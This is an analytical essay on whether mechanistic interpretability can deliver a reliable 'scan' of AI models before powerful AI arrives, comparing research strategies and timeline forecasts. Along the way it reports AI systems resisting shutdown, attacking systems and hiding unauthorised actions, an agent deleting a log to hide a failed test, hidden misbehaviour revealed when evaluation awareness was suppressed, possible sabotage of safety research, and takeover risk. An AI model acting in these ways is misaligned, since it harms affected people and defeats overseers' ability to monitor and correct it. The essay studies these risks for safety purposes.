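Nanda's pessimism is about what human researchers can achieve. He makes an exception for "Thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center". He thinks this is reasonably likely to exist before superintelligence does, but he doesn't feel able to reason about it well. Such a workforce might inspect every feature in a model individually, or find a method nobody has thought of.

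In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gave reasons to think that AI could speed up interpretability more than it speeds up the building of new models. Coding assistants did better on small new programs, which suit much interpretability work, than on the huge shared codebases used to train frontier models. Interpretability also needs less computing power, which he expects to become the main constraint once AI makes thinking and programming plentiful. However, a misaligned AI doing the research might sabotage it. Sabotage is easiest where success is a matter of judgement, and Nanda rates interpretability as middling in this respect.

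AI systems have since begun to do some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on 10 categories of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without human direction. In all 10, it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. Claude had a score to improve, though, and nobody has a comparable score for how well researchers understand a model. The experiment makes Nanda's exception more important for the parts of interpretability where researchers can measure success, so they have a reason to turn more of the field into measurable tasks.

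### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's team had already begun to do this. On 1 December 2025 he, Josh Engels and six colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which said that over the previous year the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now works on problems that it expects to matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

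The team's main tool is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, researchers might take a current model that often recognises them, try to suppress that awareness, and measure how its behaviour changes. Before starting, they should ask whether success would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. They also have to keep checking, because success on a proxy can stop reflecting progress towards the goal. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by spotting models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that lies strategically.

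This came from disappointing experience. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from about the same time, Nanda recalled that his team spent the first half of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned more, and lost some confidence in the technique, once it asked what people could do with the autoencoders.

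Proxy tasks can be broader than narrow engineering problems. An auditing game, for example, tests whether researchers can discover a hidden goal, which is close to what interpretability is for. A researcher with a theory about a model can also predict what an intervention will do and then try it. Nanda and his colleagues accept curiosity as a guide to what to explore, as long as researchers eventually show that their discovery can be used to predict or achieve something.

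Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods before designing new ones. They might reword the prompt, read the chain of thought, train a probe or steer the model. When Gemini seemed to resist being shut down, the team found the explanation by reading its reasoning and changing its instructions, and didn't need to examine its internals. More complicated methods are worth using if they work better than the simple ones.

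The team also puts time limits on exploration. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It advises researchers to set the deadline in advance and review the results with someone outside the project. Those who have found no proxy task by then may extend the deadline once. The limits are meant for people choosing among many possible projects, and the team accepts that some research, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer.

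Short timelines support these choices. If AGI is only a few years off, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, so methods that work on today's models are more likely to carry over. Researchers also have less time to recover from a year spent on the wrong approach, which makes early feedback more valuable. Someone who expects AGI to work very differently from current models has less reason to follow the advice, although Nanda and his colleagues point out that this view would undermine nearly all experimental safety research. They also argue that current models are worth studying in their own right, because they now do things that safety researchers could previously only theorise about.

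Working this way can miss important discoveries, which often come from research whose use nobody could have foreseen. The DeepMind team disagrees internally about how much weight to give this. An online critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that interpretability requires extra resources and then has to compete with black-box methods that don't, so work survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding. Tasks that test understanding directly would answer part of this objection, but researchers can only set them for the kinds of understanding they know how to measure. Nanda and his colleagues say they would like some of the field to keep pursuing the ambitious goal, but they don't want it to be the dominant one.

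They also concede that much of what they now recommend isn't mechanistic interpretability. For example, researchers can use a model's internals to steer it so that it stops noticing when it is being tested, but this may reveal nothing about how the model works. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that, even with this broad scope, the approach occupied the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff.

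### Anthropic's change of priorities

An experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, was one of DeepMind's main examples of useful work. Lindsey's own approach differed slightly from DeepMind's. He preferred to investigate a puzzling behaviour with every available tool until he understood it, and found objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. A year later, in December 2026, he announced that the whole interpretability team was turning from full decomposition towards nearer-term safety work.

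The team works on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail instead of only through small components.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a log to hide a failed test, and researchers want to find the root cause. They could rerun the episode many times from just before the deletion, with and without a line in the instructions about a tight deadline. If the agent deletes the log much less often without that line, the deadline probably contributed. They could then compare the model's activations in the two versions, suppress the patterns that differ, and see whether the deletions stop.

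Declining monitorability is one of Lindsey's reasons for the change. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it publicly, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The company also needs to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

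The team doesn't yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but thinks it can catch some problems that black-box monitoring misses. Nanda proposed a very similar role for it in 2025.

### Whether the urgency argument survives

The change of priorities follows fairly naturally from Amodei's forecasts. In April 2025 he estimated that the full scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the first systems that might need it. Anthropic's new horizon of 6 to 18 months, counted from December 2026, ends in mid-2028 at the latest. A team that wants the scan ready before those systems but expects it to be late has good reason to work on whatever it can finish sooner, and Amodei always held that partial progress was useful.

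The change does weaken the case that the full scan is within reach. Two of the leading teams that pursued complete understanding have made it a lower priority. Neither has shown it to be impossible, and DeepMind's researchers say they can't rule out success with more time and investment. But they describe near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, and they know the obstacles better than most. Unless others take up the work or AI speeds it up, the full scan will presumably arrive even later than Amodei expected.

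The new priorities could give developers a better chance of catching a misaligned model and a clearer account of what went wrong. Developers would still lack the understanding that Amodei wanted before anyone deployed powerful AI. Someone who agrees with him that deploying it without that understanding is unacceptable, and with Nanda that we will mostly continue to lack it, has a stronger reason to support a delay than either of them gives.

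## The arguments for slower science and for other methods

Some critics of the case for urgency think that hurrying harms the science, because the most useful discoveries come from patient work that nobody can schedule. Others think that researchers have already spent long enough on mechanistic interpretability and should turn to other methods, or that even successful interpretability would not make AI safe.

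### Why breakthroughs may be impossible to plan

AI safety researchers often justify a project with a theory of change, or theory of impact, which is a chain of steps from the work to the outcome they want. For example, a team might reason that if it finds the features involved in lying, it can build a lie detector, which a company can then use to catch a deceptive model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses many of its projects roughly this way.

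Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that he expects its kind of reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He said, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Before they had thought of their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world. Ngo made a similar point in 2023 about electricity, whose uses would have been very hard to describe before anyone knew what it was.

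One reason to believe this is that a plan can refer only to ideas people already have. Until researchers had the idea of superposition, they could not have proposed to undo it with a second network, even if they clearly saw the need for a lie detector.

Ngo also distinguishes engineers, who try to make models better aligned by whatever works, from scientists, who look for something fundamental about intelligence. In his view, if the scientists succeed, people will know in advance that a model is safe. He accepts that engineering might reduce the risk, but thinks this would involve "getting lucky". For example, developers who retrain a model until it stops lying in tests may well have made it honest, but they will find out only once it is in use. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that are robustly good, so he minds seeing it become more like engineering.

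Defenders of DeepMind's approach answered that most progress is incremental, and that several partial methods could greatly reduce the risk even if none of them solves alignment. Nanda and his colleagues accept that their approach may miss important discoveries, but they think the field already does too much undirected exploration relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy that work most. They therefore think the next person to join should probably do something more practical. Neither they nor Ngo, who holds the opposite view, offers figures to support their position.

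The examples of Newton and Darwin are also weaker than they look, because history has mostly forgotten the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had prompted Ngo's comment about electricity, replied that the argument proves too much. If nobody can judge research by its foreseeable uses, a funder has no more reason to support interpretability than any other interesting subject. Darwin also had about twenty years to work on his theory before publishing it. Ngo's argument gives a good reason to protect some undirected research, but it can't show that the results will arrive before powerful AI.

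### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI. In December 2025 he published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the goal DeepMind had just abandoned. He wants researchers to understand neural networks fully, and he thinks they can measure their progress towards that goal.

Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can spend days on a false theory of the bug. A proper debugger, which shows the program's state at every step, often reveals at once that several assumptions were mistaken. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when researchers can't settle a question from outward behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming.

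He also wants knowledge that will outlast today's models, since he thinks AGI will probably look very different. People sometimes fix software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works, without knowing when it will break again. An alignment method that works for unknown reasons is fragile in the same way. If researchers knew why it worked, they would have a better idea of which changes to a model might defeat it. DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current ones, so he and the team disagree about the future as well as about research style.

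Gao doesn't share Ngo's suspicion of measurable goals. He proposes to test descriptions of features and circuits by changing a model to match them and checking whether it still works. Suppose researchers think a feature stands for cities in Texas. Using only that description, they predict how strongly the feature should respond to each word of a new text, then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the model then predicts the text much worse, the description was wrong or incomplete. To test a circuit, they can replace the output of every part outside it with that part's average output and see whether the model can still do the task the circuit is supposed to explain.

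Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one, so few people want to do the extra work. Gao thinks the field should reward rigour more. A team in a hurry has a reason to choose the easier test, and this is perhaps the most concrete way urgency could harm the science.

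As evidence of progress, he compares recent results with a well-known 2022 account of how a small language model picks the right name in a sentence about two people, choosing "Mary" over "John". The circuit in that account had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. The heads had 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in all, and the account left out much of the rest of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Someone can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

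Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. He guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. Next, he wants to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he hopes would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

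One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could reach full understanding. The commenter argued that if full understanding means a person can answer any question about a model, nobody can hold that much detail in their head. If the person can take unlimited time over each question, they still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change the answer. If a well-supported answer is enough, the ambitious programme starts to resemble the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, partly because it may apply to future models that differ from today's. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff.

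### Estimating rare failures mathematically

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to develop a mathematical basis for explaining neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes ARC's aim as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe without having to see it cause one.

A simple network shows why this might be possible. Suppose one neuron takes two inputs, multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, and adds the results. A total above 30 causes a catastrophic failure. The inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so 30 is six standard deviations above the average. Using the formula for the bell curve, we can calculate that the chance of failure is about one in a billion. If we instead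 tested the neuron on a million random pairs of inputs, we would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure.

Real networks have many layers, and the numbers in them soon stop following simple curves. ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that every type of network still has a calculation of this kind that does at least as well as testing on random inputs, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has found such a method for one simple type of network. It estimates the network's average output from the weights alone, with less computation than testing needs for the same accuracy.

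Winer calls these methods "mechanistic", and admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, researchers may not assume that they do so on every input. A deceptive model depends on this kind of assumption, because it behaves well wherever people look.

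Breaking the model into small parts isn't enough to avoid the problem. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who examined neurons one at a time would find nothing wrong. Winer wants to divide the calculation into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they "can't conspire" to produce a bad result that none of them shows alone.

ARC hopes eventually to watch a model during training, detect each new structure as it forms, and use it to improve the estimate. Developers could then train the model until its estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably low. But the best results so far are for networks with random weights, which contain no concealed plans. ARC still needs tools to detect learned structure, a way to describe the messages real users send, and a mathematical definition of a good or bad outcome. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, has written that researchers understand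 less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

The obvious difficulty is time. In a November 2026 interview, ARC's head, Paul Christiano, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). People could hardly finish ARC's programme that quickly without AI help. A long delay in AI development or a great deal of research by AI systems might make both ARC's programme and Gao's feasible. ARC may be better placed to make use of AI systems, because its problems divide easily among many workers and anyone can check whether a new method beats random testing. Someone who expects neither a long delay nor much research by AI systems should probably treat this work as insurance in case powerful AI comes late.

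### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should get less support rather than more time. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) replied to Amodei's essay by arguing that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken idea of what AI models are.

They regard a model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole does things that no part does. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't add up what every neuron contributes to a thought. People can't even explain many of their own decisions. A driver may choose one parking space over the next because of many small influences and be unable to name any of them.

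Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough to keep in mind probably couldn't capture an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Researchers would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion, and if they could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

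They support this with a record of methods that looked promising and then disappointed.

| Method | What looked promising | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, from 2015 | Single neurons in image models seemed to respond to things such as whiskers | Many neurons also responded to unrelated things |
| Saliency maps | The maps highlighted the parts of an image that a person would think important | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values |
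| Studies of single neurons in BERT, a language model | The sentences that most activated a neuron had a clear pattern | The pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | DeepMind found a group of neurons involved in a task | It took months, and the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
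| Sparse autoencoders | They seemed to split activations into meaningful features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", and that planners should assume the field will not work out. They don't ask researchers to stop altogether, but recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining what each part does. Researchers can, for example, steer a model with a pattern associated with honesty. One argument for this approach is that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them. Hendrycks helped to develop the approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

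*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, responds to claims that the field has produced nothing. In 2013 two researchers used a new method for explaining image models to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue patterns they have already seen in a text, led to better designs for another type of network. These examples refute the claim that interpretability never produces anything useful. But most of them made AI more capable, so they are weak evidence that interpretability has made AI safer.

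The argument about size is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model to one person. Investigators can explain why an aeroplane crashed without describing every part of it, and researchers may be able to explain one bad decision by a model in the same way. ARC's method wouldn't need a short explanation, because its result would be a number. But the point about unusual cases still holds for any attempt to rule out every dangerous decision.

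The comparison with other complex systems also supports less than it seems to. Doctors diagnose most illnesses from symptoms, but they can trace sickle-cell disease to a single change in one protein. Some dangerous behaviour in AI may also have a simple local cause, and researchers can find out only by looking for one.

Work on unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, shows why it can matter how a method works. Hendrycks and Hiscott list unlearning among the successes of representation engineering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and single neurons helped to show how. This supports Nanda's warning that an intervention can work for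 a different reason from the one researchers assume, though it doesn't prove that every top-down method has the same fault. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In practice, the disagreement has narrowed. Representation engineering is still interpretability in the broad sense, because it uses a model's activations. DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved in the same direction. The remaining dispute is over how much support to give people such as Gao, who are still trying to understand networks fully.

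### An earlier argument for doing without interpretability

In a 2023 essay, Segerie went further than Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argued that people can probably achieve the safety goals of interpretability better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he expected that it would have found the deception mainly by prompting the model.

He was most confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or knowing when someone is testing the model, are also combinations of many harmless features. Removing harmless features such as knowledge of the date and of users' needs would make the model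 less useful.

Segerie also used Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but would still do so if the chance came.

Instead, he recommended attacking models with adversarial inputs, checking their answers for consistency, and building small deceptive models to study. Hubinger replied that he supported studying deception in other ways, but thought detecting or preventing it without interpretability would be even harder. For instance, a model's written reasoning may not reveal its deception in any form people can read.

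Later events have partly supported both of them. OpenAI's investigators understood the attack on Hugging Face by reading what an agent had written, much as Segerie would have expected. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. The result from the tests alone was therefore wrong. Segerie has since written that some of his claims are now incorrect and that sparse autoencoders and representation engineering made him more hopeful about the field, though he stands by his view of what safety researchers should prioritise.

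### Why finding a problem may not fix it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, doubts that interpretability would be enough even if it worked. In October 2026 he responded to Cammarata's new essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which was much more hopeful about understanding networks. He argued that finding the concepts in a network falls far short of predicting what it will think, and that detecting a problem doesn't fix it.

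Chess roughly illustrates the gap between knowing a system's concepts and predicting its behavior. Someone who could see that a chess program was representing "exposed king" and "trapped bishop" would know something about the position it was evaluating. But they could not predict its next move unless they could also follow how it weighed those features against everything else. If the program were much stronger than they were, they might not understand the move even after seeing it.

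Detecting a problem doesn't fix it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that engineers will respond to an alarm by retraining the AI until it hides its thoughts better and the alarms stop. Even engineers who avoided this mistake would need to know what to change. Yudkowsky and Soares began working on alignment before today's training methods dominated the field, when they thought people would probably have to learn how intelligence works to build it. They expected alignment to be difficult even then, partly because an AI would change itself over time. Reading a model's thoughts would therefore be only one step back towards a problem they already considered hard.

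Yudkowsky isn't hostile to the research itself. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* he describes a demonstration that he applauded hard. A language model had ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Researchers examined its strongest activations and found some associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

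In that case, finding the problem did show how to fix it, at least for one question. But the same change would presumably make the model worse at putting dates in order, so it was not a general fix. The model's error also involved no deception, so the model had no reason to resist the correction, whereas a model that was deceiving its developers might have a reason to.

However, developers can benefit from an alarm without repairing the model. They can withdraw it, keep it away from important systems, or train another one differently. An alarm might also supply the evidence that Amodei thinks could enable a slowdown, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. A tool that only detects problems could still prevent a catastrophe if people heeded the warning.

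## Forecasts of powerful AI and of interpretability

A tool that detects dangerous models can prevent a catastrophe only if it works before people rely on those models. The case for urgency therefore depends on forecasts of powerful AI and of interpretability, and on whether AI itself will change which comes first.

### The gap between Amodei's two dates

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, if it stayed on its current trajectory. By that forecast, the MRI would arrive between April 2030 and April 2035. The table shows how long people would have powerful AI before having a reliable way to scan it.

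| Powerful AI arrives | Wait if the scan is ready in April 2030 | Wait if the scan is ready in April 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| End of 2027 | 2.3 years | 7.3 years |

Amodei hoped that chip export controls would give democracies a two-year lead. If they used all of it for interpretability and the wait for a scan were 2.3 years, they would still go about four months without one. With a one-year lead, the gap would be about 16 months.

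Amodei could still be right that such a lead would decide whether the scan worked in time, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest date for powerful AI. If powerful AI came at the end of 2028 instead, a two-year delay would last until the end of 2030, several months after the earliest forecast date for the scan. "Within" 5 to 10 years also doesn't strictly rule out an earlier success. Interpretability could easily be late on these forecasts, but it won't necessarily be.

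### Anthropic's weaker goal for 2027

The same essay also gives Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", which is much less than a full scan. Tools that reliably found six of a model's ten serious problems would meet the goal, even if one of the four they missed was a tendency to deceive. Amodei was prepared to bet on the scan but gave no odds for the 2027 goal. If Anthropic meets it, developers will have useful tools that still miss some problems at about the time he thought powerful AI might arrive.

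In February 2026 the company set a related goal for 1 October, part of which was to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had moderate confidence in this part and high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability. It also warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than releasing the model.

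On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal in its current form, saying it wanted to think about which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. That is progress, but Anthropic didn't say what share of problems the tools detect, which is what the 2027 goal concerns. In December its interpretability team thought white-box monitoring wasn't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, which suggests that the tools still need to improve.

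### How the forecasts have held up

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders, whom readers may suspect of exaggerating how fast AI will improve, were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

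The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

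Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18. Applying it to a longer forecast is a stretch, but the end of 2027 was 2.7 years away when Amodei wrote, and three times that would be about eight years, or 2033. Powerful AI might then arrive after the first scans. However, a company leader also made the forecast about scans, so there would need to be a reason to triple only the time to powerful AI.

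*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI research automating itself and producing superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, assessed its early accuracy in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Todd estimates 70 to 90%. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

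Anthropic's own expectations have changed only a little. In May 2026 it referred in passing to "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed", or mid-2027 to mid-2028. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, a scan in April 2030 would be just under two years late, so a two-year lead would barely cover the gap.

### The acceleration inside Anthropic

All these forecasts depend on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this. The evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast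 as before, and faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. They suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

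Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Still, a figure near 2 is hard to dismiss, since the evaluators reached their conclusion after seeing the redacted material.

Progress in AI can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a larger part than AI labour in late 2025. If the current acceleration came from a new training technique, it might fade once developers had exploited the technique. Acceleration from AI labour could compound, as each model helps to build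 a better one.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the review.

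### What forecasters expect now

Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that developers don't slow down. He also told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked more like 10% than 1%. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said it was slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

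Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens if AI systems improve AI research while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AIs to use those resources so much more efficiently that progress keeps accelerating. Erdil gives this only a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. METR found that research at Anthropic is now faster, but this doesn't show how far AI can speed up its own development before computing power limits it.

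The case for urgency doesn't depend on Kokotajlo being right. If Erdil's estimate is correct, there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive before even the early date for the scan. Most people would prepare for a risk of that size if the harm were serious enough. But if powerful AI arrives at Erdil's median date, researchers will have more than a decade to pursue full understanding, so someone who shares that forecast has good reason to fund slow work as well as tools for the next year.

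### Whether AI labour changes the order

AI could speed up interpretability as well as capabilities. Suppose that interpretability needs W more years at today's pace and powerful AI is T years away at today's pace. AI then makes interpretability research s times as fast and progress in capabilities c times as fast. The scan arrives after W/s years and powerful AI after T/c years, so interpretability comes first only if

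W/s < T/c, or equivalently s/c > W/T.

With W = 5 and T = 2, which are roughly Amodei's figures in April 2025, s must be more than 2.5 times c.

| c | s | Powerful AI arrives after | Scan arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 5 years | Scan 3 years late |
| 2 | 1 | 1 year | 5 years | Scan 4 years late |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year | 2.5 years | Scan 1.5 years late |
| 2 | 5 | 1 year | 1 year | Both arrive together |
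| 2 | 10 | 1 year | 6 months | Scan 6 months early |

If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and interpretability research, powerful AI still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 3 years to 1.5. A pause in capabilities research would then need to last only half as long, provided researchers could keep using AI for interpretability during it. Amodei's one- or two-year lead looks slightly too short on his original dates, but it might then be enough.

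Treating W, the amount of work, as fixed is optimistic about interpretability, because larger models are more complicated and the work may grow while researchers are doing it.

Current forecasts of powerful AI already allow for AI speeding up capabilities, so applying c to them would count the same acceleration twice. Without c, interpretability comes first if s is greater than W/T. Amodei's dates for the scan are 3.3 and 8.3 years after December 2026. The table gives the value of s at which the scan would arrive on the same date as powerful AI.

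| Powerful AI arrives | Related forecast | s needed for a scan due in 2030 | s needed for a scan due in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Christiano gives this about a one-in-three chance | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| End of 2028 | Kokotajlo gives more than 50% by this date | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Start of 2040 | Close to Erdil's median | No speed-up needed | No speed-up needed |

The three forecasters don't all mean the same thing by powerful AI, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The table is also based on the assumption that work on the scan has kept to Amodei's schedule, which is doubtful now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made full understanding a lower priority.

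### How large the speed-up might be

METR's assessment estimates c at one company, but not s. Cotra's analysis of that estimate gives some idea of what s could be. It starts from the point that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally to that work, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

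Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, as if each had ten days to work in for every calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Kwa (2026), also of METR, was more cautious. He inferred from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

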